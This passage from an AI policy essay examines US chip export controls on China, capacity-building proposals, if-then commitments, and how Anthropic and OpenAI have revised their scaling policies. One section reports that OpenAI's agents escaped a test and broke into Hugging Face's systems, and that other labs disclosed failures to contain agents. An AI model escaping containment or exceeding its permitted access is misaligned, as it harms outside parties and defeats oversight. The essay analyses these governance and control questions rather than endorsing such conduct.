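In a speech shortly before the first controls, Sullivan rejected the old practice of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (quoted in ChinaTalk). The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023, and in January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop that rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that controls on particular countries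 might only move smuggling elsewhere, as had already happened when smugglers turned to Southeast Asia.

The administration then changed direction several times over the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the Biden controls did not cover. It restricted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Semafor reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended the sales with the backfire argument, telling an interviewer that if China isn't buying American chips, it is making its own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made the same case at greater length. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) observed that this turned the controls into something like a bargaining tool.

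In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the much more powerful H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling it while withholding newer designs could slow China's drive for chip independence without giving up the American lead. From January 2026 the Commerce Department considered applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including American testing, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to customers in the United States.

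Beijing then refused most of the chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May, but that they pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips passed through the United States, and wanted companies to use domestic chips. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter ending in October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

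The refusal counts against the view that selling chips will discourage China from making them. It fits Chhabra's view that China buys a technology until it can make its own, then shuts out the foreign supplier. He dates the decisive shock to American action against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, during Trump's first term, well before the chip controls. If China now builds its industry equally fast with or without American chips, the lead in the model shrinks by 20 percent a year either way, so the crossover disappears and controls are better at every date.

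There are two reasons not to go quite that far. China was responding to a supplier that had repeatedly changed its terms, and might have relied more on one with stable terms. And if Beijing itself keeps American chips out, keeping the controls would achieve less, because lifting them would change little.

### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule in November 2026 to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments this way (BIS, 2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of how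 much a chip can compute. That limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so each internet company that obtained 10,000 H200s has about thirteen times that amount.

The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones and can cover chips already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. American companies operating in those five countries can qualify for an exemption.

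The administration may tighten the controls again. At the end of November, Hassett said it would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, written for the state-run Global Times. Fifteen months earlier, Hassett had used the backfire argument to defend sales.

### How much computing power China has

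Smuggling may have supplied more chips than legal trade. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a second-hand summary. If each chip and its supporting equipment used 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips. The estimate is uncertain because smugglers do not report their shipments. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad, according to the same summary.

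China's own chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* compares Huawei's and Nvidia's announced plans and finds that China will not match the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, until the end of 2027. At the time of the comparison, the best American chip was about four times as powerful as the best Chinese one. The chip Nvidia plans for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei plans for that year.

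Either company may miss the targets in its roadmap. Performance per chip also doesn't account for how many chips Chinese factories can make. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the opinion newsletter Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*. That 60 percent growth would narrow the gap in computing power only if American supply grew more slowly.

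On balance, this evidence favours controls if timelines are short. If the gap between chips widens through 2027, the lead may grow at first, whereas in the model it shrinks from the start, and any crossover would come later. But it is weak evidence about 2035, because a Chinese industry that will eventually catch up could look much the same in its first few years as one that never will.

### Planning without knowing the date

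A planner who cannot choose between the timelines can look for measures that restrict China's current chip supply without speeding up the development of its domestic chip industry. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Effect on China's supply now | Effect on China's chip industry | Best if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling advanced chips | Reduces it, apart from smuggling | Probably speeds it up | Early |
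| Limits on renting chips abroad | Reduces it | Probably speeds it up | Early |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Reduces it, because Chinese AI chips need the memory | Slows it | Early or late |
| Controls on chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | Little at first | Slows it, though China may develop its own machines | Late, with some benefit earlier |
| Selling older chips | Increases it, if Beijing lets them in | May slow it | Late |

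Controls on memory, machines and parts come closest to working on every timeline, but they risk retaliation. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Such retaliation would do harm no matter when transformative AI arrived.

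It is therefore worth being careful about calling any of these measures low-regret. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include extending the American lead over China among the areas where they see low-regret options, because it would buy time to manage AI's risks. One of their conditions is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely. Controls on equipment might meet it. A tighter ban on chips would have difficulty doing so if it also brought forward a strong Chinese industry. (Saif Khan was one of the officials who designed the original controls.)

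Governments could also write the assumed timeline into the policy. The Commerce Department might state, for example, that it expects the controls to increase the American lead until 2033, that it puts the chance of transformative AI before then at 40 percent, and that it expects Chinese factories to remain below a specified output. An official who later wanted to change the policy would have to explain which of these assumptions had failed. Outsiders can ask for such a statement in comments on the November rule, which the department is accepting until 19 January 2027.

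A fixed review every two years would let the government update its estimates without responding to every new forecast. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 show why a fixed schedule matters. A Chinese company that has seen Washington ban a chip, allow it and then reconsider has good reason to buy what it can while still investing in domestic chips, so the United States gets the disadvantages of both banning and allowing sales. Sullivan told The Wire China that he had expected the next administration to keep the controls and was surprised when it loosened them. A control that lapses before transformative AI arrives may strengthen China's chip industry without leaving the United States a lead.

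The review should consider the years in which AI might arrive as well as the current lead. In the model, controls still look successful in January 2031, when the lead is 4.1 instead of 3.0, but the crossover is only two years away. Lifting the controls in 2033 would not return the government to the path without them, because China would already have its factories. If by 2031 most of the probability for AI's arrival had moved to dates after the crossover, it would make sense to shift effort from restricting chips to restricting equipment. If AI seemed likely within a year or two, there would be a strong case for keeping both restrictions.

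## Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

A government that adopts chip controls is implicitly betting on when transformative AI will arrive. Some policy researchers think governments can avoid most such bets. They want officials to recruit experts, collect information and prepare flexible rules now, and to impose burdensome restrictions only if they prove necessary. Two American proposals from 2026 develop this idea in detail.

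### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published *Radical Optionality* on 20 April 2026. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its benefits and risks.
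- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts building will probably be too late to respond well.

Many of the measures that Winter and Bullock recommend concern information. Companies would publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks and send more sensitive material, such as safety test results, to an agency that can keep it secret. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law. Agencies and allied governments would set up secure channels in advance for sharing what they learned, because nobody can improvise these in an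 emergency.

Governments would also pay more for technical staff, and the United States might keep a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in a crisis. It would give its AI testing body a permanent basis in law, write voluntary security standards for AI companies, and leave state AI laws in place until Congress decided what should replace them.

Legislatures would let agencies update important definitions, which can become outdated quickly. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. If SB 1047 had become law, changing its threshold would have taken a new bill, and an agency could have changed it much faster.

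Winter and Bullock claim that all this would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, since taxpayers would bear the cost. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That description leaves out work such as running the tests and having lawyers check the report. Still, the companies didn't object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

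Winter and Bullock's claim about public money is harder to accept. They would let governments spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over". Under the break-even rule, though, a measure's value depends on the harm it averts, and a third evaluation team may add little to the first two. An agency that hires more experts may also take them from a company's safety team.

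They also concede that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not coming. Their programme is therefore designed for a wide range of arrival dates, but much of it may not be low-regret.

### Neither the market nor precaution

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for "permissionless innovation", the view that governments should enforce existing laws and otherwise leave AI alone. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on burning dirtier fuels. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have military uses of comparable importance. They therefore think that people who would leave AI entirely to the market are tacitly assuming it will never become that powerful. They add that a government with no expertise is likely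 to regulate harshly and badly once it becomes alarmed.

Winter and Bullock also reject the precautionary principle. Its strictest form forbids developers from doing anything risky until they have proved it safe. This would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future, and it ignores the harm that regulation can do. A more careful version applies only to catastrophes and holds that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one, and that if democracies restricted their research, authoritarian states would continue theirs. These points show that the effect of restrictions on the total risk is uncertain, not that restrictions would raise it.

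The third approach they criticize is "anticipatory governance", in which regulators predict where a technology is going and write the rules in advance. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

Where evidence is lacking, Winter and Bullock rely on the fact that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle. It is especially rough here because their definition compares transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases provide little evidence of a pattern. Their political argument is stronger. A treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want one have reason to support better-informed regulators in the meantime.

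### The 23 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, responded on 6 August. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but much less about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They therefore looked for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret, and set five conditions. A measure should:

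1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

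| Area | Number of recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Laws on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money and staff for the American testing body |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | Ways to check what a data centre is doing |
| Resilience | 2 | Early warning of new pathogens |
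| American lead over China | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

The testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and the institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, which also has to cover computing and other costs. CAISI would report directly to a senior official, place staff inside AI companies, and sign contracts to support the companies' safety research. The plan easily meets the third condition, because the government needs to understand AI in any case. It less clearly meets the fifth, because officials who work in a company's offices and help pay for its research may find it awkward to give its models a bad report.

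The verification proposals would help rivals check that each is keeping an agreement. For instance, a meter on a data centre's power supply might show whether the centre is training a new model or running an existing one, since the two use electricity in different patterns. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. If nobody needs an agreement, most of the benefit disappears, so the case for these proposals under the third condition rests mainly on their low cost.

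An early-warning system for pathogens is more likely to be useful however AI develops, because it would work against a natural pandemic as well as one engineered with the help of AI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year sequencing genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics to detect unfamiliar diseases.

The proposals on electricity fit the conditions less well. Congress would speed up permits for power lines and set up a fund, financed by data-centre developers, that could raise an estimated $15 billion to $25 billion over five years. A stronger grid is useful without transformative AI, but new transmission projects take about ten years on average, which is far too long if transformative AI arrives soon. More electricity for data centres would also power the research whose risks the list is meant to reduce. Fist and colleagues include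 these proposals because they would help extend the American lead over China.

The table checks these four recommendations, and one on voluntary disclosure, against the five conditions.

| Recommendation | 1. Targets only dangerous development | 2. Does not slow the spread of AI | 3. Cheap or useful anyway | 4. Fair to the cautious | 5. Hard to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand CAISI | Restricts nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
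| Develop verification | Yes, if agreements are narrow | Yes | Cheap | Yes | Mostly |
| Detect pathogens | Restricts nothing | Yes | Useful | Yes | Yes |
| Build up the grid | No, may speed it up | Yes | Useful but expensive | Yes | Mostly |
| Voluntary disclosure by companies | Restricts nothing | Yes | Cheap | Doubtful | Yes |

The disclosure proposal asks companies to publish how much of their research they have automated and how they divide their computing power, but Fist and colleagues don't want the law to require it. A company that volunteers this information helps its rivals and gets nothing in return, which puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies already know most of the general science. That reply is less convincing for details about a particular company, and a legal duty on all companies would be fairer.

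Security can become expensive too. The list includes a government data centre that could withstand hacking by a hostile state. A small prototype would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-sized one $277 million to $345 million. These sums cover the building but not the inconvenience of working under such strict rules.

### "No regret" and "regretful"

Until March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued only for measures like these, which he called "no regret" actions, meaning that they help whenever powerful AI arrives. His examples were independent testing, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies. That month, in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that these would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

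On such a short timeline, governments and companies might need actions that they would regret if AI came late. Clark gave three examples:

- Extreme security could protect AI companies from spies, but would make life miserable for their staff and slow their work. Companies might later abandon it altogether.
- Compulsory testing by outsiders before release could catch dangerous models, but would add delay and might provoke a political backlash.
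- Dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade politicians. But they could give criminals ideas, and a false alarm would discredit later warnings, as Ord fears too.

Security appears in both of Clark's lists, so whether a measure is regretful depends on how far it goes. People also disagree about how burdensome the same measure would be. An online preview of *Radical Optionality* includes "voluntary and mandatory government testing regimes" in a programme that is meant to place only a negligible burden on companies, while Clark considers compulsory testing extremely costly. His company would have to undergo the tests, so he has a reason to exaggerate the cost, but he also knows more about it.

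By August 2026, Clark was writing that the 23 recommendations would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). That is compatible with his earlier doubt, because having more moves does not guarantee that any will be enough.

Cheap preparation can, however, make a regretful action available at the right moment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compulsory testing costs 4 units in any case and averts 10 units of harm if transformative AI arrives within a few years, which has a 20 percent chance. Imposing testing today would lose 2 units on average. Suppose instead that the government spends 0.3 units on evaluators and a draft law, and imposes testing only when it sees transformative AI coming. If it would see the arrival coming in time in three cases out of four, it gains 0.6 units on average. If it would do so in only one case out of four,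 it gains nothing on average. On the shortest timelines, the warning may be brief and the evaluators still untrained, so Clark's judgement still holds for the case he had in mind.

### Would officials misuse the powers?

The example assumes the government never imposes compulsory testing when it isn't needed. Doing so would waste 4 units. If the chance of this were above about 19 percent in the futures where AI does not arrive soon, the average gain of 0.6 would disappear. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only if officials can be trusted to leave the measure unused most of the time.

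Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously. They rely partly on oversight by elected politicians and partly on measures that mostly give officials knowledge and staff instead of powers to forbid things. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. Their example of the danger is a dispute in which, as they see it, the American government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its lawful position in a contract negotiation with the Pentagon. In a real emergency, though, a government might want to do what the American government threatened to do then, such as force a company to change a model. As one safeguard, they suggest a law barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

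Leaving out emergency powers makes the programme safer, but it is also much of the reason the programme costs so little. In Mengesha and colleagues' trial, the ability to contain an AI system already in use changed the course of a crisis more often than any other capability. A government that had followed *Radical Optionality* closely might know that such a system was dangerous but still need a new law to switch it off. It would still have to make the most difficult decision, which is who may stop an AI company and under what conditions.

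The fifth condition in the Institute for Progress's list has a gap because it covers only new regulators. Fist and colleagues also want the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency to help AI companies monitor their software, improve physical surveillance and mislead foreign spies. Existing intelligence agencies with better access to AI companies seem at least as open to misuse as a few more scientists at CAISI, though there may be good reasons for the agencies to help, given how valuable the models are.

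### Building institutions before a disaster

It is also hard to persuade politicians to pay for protection against something that has not happened. According to *Radical Optionality*, companies, campaigners and the Trump administration broadly agree publicly that the United States needs more AI testing. Yet Congress has treated bills to set up a federal testing system as gestures with no serious chance of passing. It passed only 27 laws in 2023.

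Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, which shows that a government can act before an AI disaster. Governments of both main parties have made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of its performance targets. American arrangements have been less stable. The Commerce Department dropped its reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it, and CAISI still lacked a firm legal basis when Winter and Bullock wrote. Keeping an institution through a change of government may be harder than creating one without a visible threat.

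By the summer of 2026 the threat was easier to see. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. AISI's failure shows that testing dangerous systems carries risk even when a government does it.

Public alarm can lead to bans rather than better regulators. Fist and colleagues report that New York had paused permits for very large data centres and that fourteen states were considering moratoriums. Governments can write a ban faster than they can staff a testing programme, and a ban is easier to explain to voters. Supporters of capacity-building therefore have good reason to draft their bills before the next scare, but Clark's warning about demonstrations applies if they try to create the scare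 themselves.

### Resilience and the common ground

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

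*AI as Normal Technology* argues that policy can't be based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is nothing like the data that insurers use to set prices. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the paper lists its four kinds of resilience measure. Some protect democratic institutions, some build the technical and political means of defence, and some help whatever course AI takes. The last kind assumes that AI remains under human control, so by the paper's own classification, part of the programme depends on one view of the future.

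Unlike optionality, resilience doesn't require anyone to decide when to use it. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from an AI-run attack whether or not an official sees the attack coming. Resilience also leaves less power for anyone to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay on the downsides of extraordinary intervention, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces. According to Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with them, they object that such interventions restrict people because of harms that have not occurred, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes. These objections apply much more to a halt on AI research than to anything in *Radical Optionality*.

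The weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build, so a country will have less of it in place if transformative AI arrives soon. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, by the end of the year. That left about four months to strengthen defences, and they estimated that AI's abilities in cyberattacks were doubling roughly every five months. The problem may be worse in biology, where an attacker mainly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while a defender needs factories, equipment and stockpiles.

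AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the argument's claims that societies should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough, and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without also giving it the right aims.

Despite this, the two sides agreed on a good deal. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that governments need the expertise to follow AI, that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test systems both during and after training. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and opposed giving current AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that AI rapidly improving itself in secret would be dangerous and that governments should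 watch for it, although Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it would lead to superintelligence.

Authors who expect very different futures support capacity-building, which is better evidence for it than a survey of like-minded experts would be. But they mean different things by capacity-building. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect most methods of control to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people, so they see a well-informed government as only a first step.

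Some of what the group agreed on has also changed. In 2025 everyone in the group thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The group's *AI 2027* members agreed only narrowly, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later the AI Futures Project thought that AI of roughly this kind might well arrive before 2028. The shared policies did not depend on the date, so they still apply, but there may be less time to carry them out.

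### The evaluation bodies in late 2026

All these proposals need government staff who can test advanced models and understand the results. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have part of what is needed.

Britain has the most money to prepare for regulating AI. In April 2026, its AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Radical Optionality*. AISI tests advanced models before release, shares results with CAISI, and sometimes runs tests jointly with it. But British law does not oblige AI companies to give AISI access, and most of the leading companies are American, so it depends heavily on their goodwill.

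The United States has the companies but a much smaller testing body, CAISI. The $84 million budget and staff of 184 are targets, not its present size. Companies have generally submitted to its tests voluntarily. Federal law requires hardly any disclosure about automated AI research, and outsiders depend almost entirely for what they know about it on what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases". California and New York require companies to publish how they manage serious risks, but Fist and colleagues point out that neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

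The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice write detailed reports on each model's safety, and sometimes have to send them to the European AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act's duty to report incidents in light of its purpose.

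Both the EU and the United States have trouble hiring. Private companies can offer many times a government salary, recruitment is slow, and the EU is also under pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

Access to AI companies' internal evidence may be the easiest thing to improve before 2027. METR could study the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence. An agency with secure facilities and a legal right to the same material could show it to ministers without making it public, and would keep its access even if the company disliked the findings.

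## Rules that start on a date and rules that start at a capability

A government that can test advanced AI well still has to decide which results would make it act, and it can write that decision into a rule beforehand. Some rules take effect on a fixed date, and others when AI reaches a stated capability. People who disagree about timelines can still agree on a rule tied to a capability.

### Capability, test and response

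A rule that starts at a capability is usually called an "if-then commitment". In Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the commitment is that if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is not a neutral judge of it, because he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy.

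Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability, or "tripwire", is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the company may release it only in a form that reliably defeats attempts to extract such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

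The test is the hardest part to design. Ideally, researchers would see whether novices with the model succeed more often at making and releasing a weapon than novices without it, but they can't ask people to do that with real weapons. They can substitute a harmless organism, which is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most tests in 2024 only checked whether a model could answer questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the response begins when the capability seems near.

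Someone who expects the capability next year can support the commitment because it will soon bring protections, and someone who expects it in 2050, or never, can support it because it requires little more than paying for tests. But protections take time to build. If they take two years and the tests give three months' warning, the company has to start building before the warning or pause for 21 months once it reaches the capability. Karnofsky says companies should forecast when their models will reach the capability and hire staff accordingly. That is sensible, but it brings back the disagreement about timelines, because a company that expects the capability in 2050 will not hire anyone yet.

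If-then commitments also suit only some dangers. Karnofsky recommends them for catastrophes that someone can prevent, not for harm that builds up through many small incidents. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed six capabilities that might warrant them. He hoped the methods would be mature enough for regulation by about autumn 2026, but warned that they might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

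### Laws that start on a date

Legislatures have mostly preferred dates. The table lists the main ones in the European Union, New York and Illinois.

| Law | What begins | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks | January 2027 |
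| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, previously August 2026 |
| Illinois law | Audits of AI developers | 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as toys and lifts | August 2028, previously August 2027 |

The EU's delays took effect in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that forecast is right, there is roughly an even chance that the Illinois audits and the EU's product rules will start after AI reaches that level. The EU's rules on high-risk uses would start slightly earlier, at the start of December 2027. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years, so on his forecast there is about a 90 percent chance that all of these laws will be in force first.

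The EU's delay matters less for transformative AI than it might seem, because the postponed duties protect people such as job applicants from faulty or biased systems and would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. The duties for general-purpose models are more relevant, and they began to apply before 2027.

With a fixed date, nobody has to prove that AI has crossed a threshold, and companies know when they must be ready. But legislators can move a date as easily as a company can reinterpret a threshold. The European Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties once technical standards were ready, with the new dates as final deadlines. That trigger would have depended on whether regulators were ready rather than on what AI could do.

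A law could also combine the two approaches. Illinois, for example, could start its audits in 2028 or three months after a public agency finds that AI does most of a leading company's research, whichever comes first. Legislators who think transformative AI is far off would expect the second trigger to change nothing, and those who expect it soon would get the audits when they think they need them. New York's law already combines the approaches to some extent, because it requires companies to publish their own frameworks from a fixed date, and those frameworks often contain capability thresholds.

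### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow its recommendations for the industry alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

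Anthropic still makes two promises to delay. First, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries most people. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

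Anthropic (2026) reports that it could often tell that a model was approaching a capability threshold but not whether the model had passed it. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, developers have more powerful models. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

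Anthropic did keep one important commitment in May 2025, when it activated its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution, without being sure that its models required them. It has since promised to maintain or improve those protections. But in the same month, it narrowed the associated security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It had already weakened another trigger in October 2024, when it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level first specified, did not justify the stricter protections. Both changes may have been justified, because early thresholds can be badly chosen, but a company that sets its own thresholds and judges whether they were mistakes can always find a reason to carry on.

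Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His 2024 essay recommended such an escape clause for when a developer without these commitments is close to building a more capable model. But Anthropic wrote in February that a situation where it paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of that situation, before the pledge had forced it to pause.

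By July Anthropic had published four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). Frequent revision helps a company learn from experience, but outsiders can't rely on a commitment that may change within weeks.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework faced a more direct test in August 2026. The framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

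Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever the model was used as an agent. Karnofsky recommends this kind of buffer.

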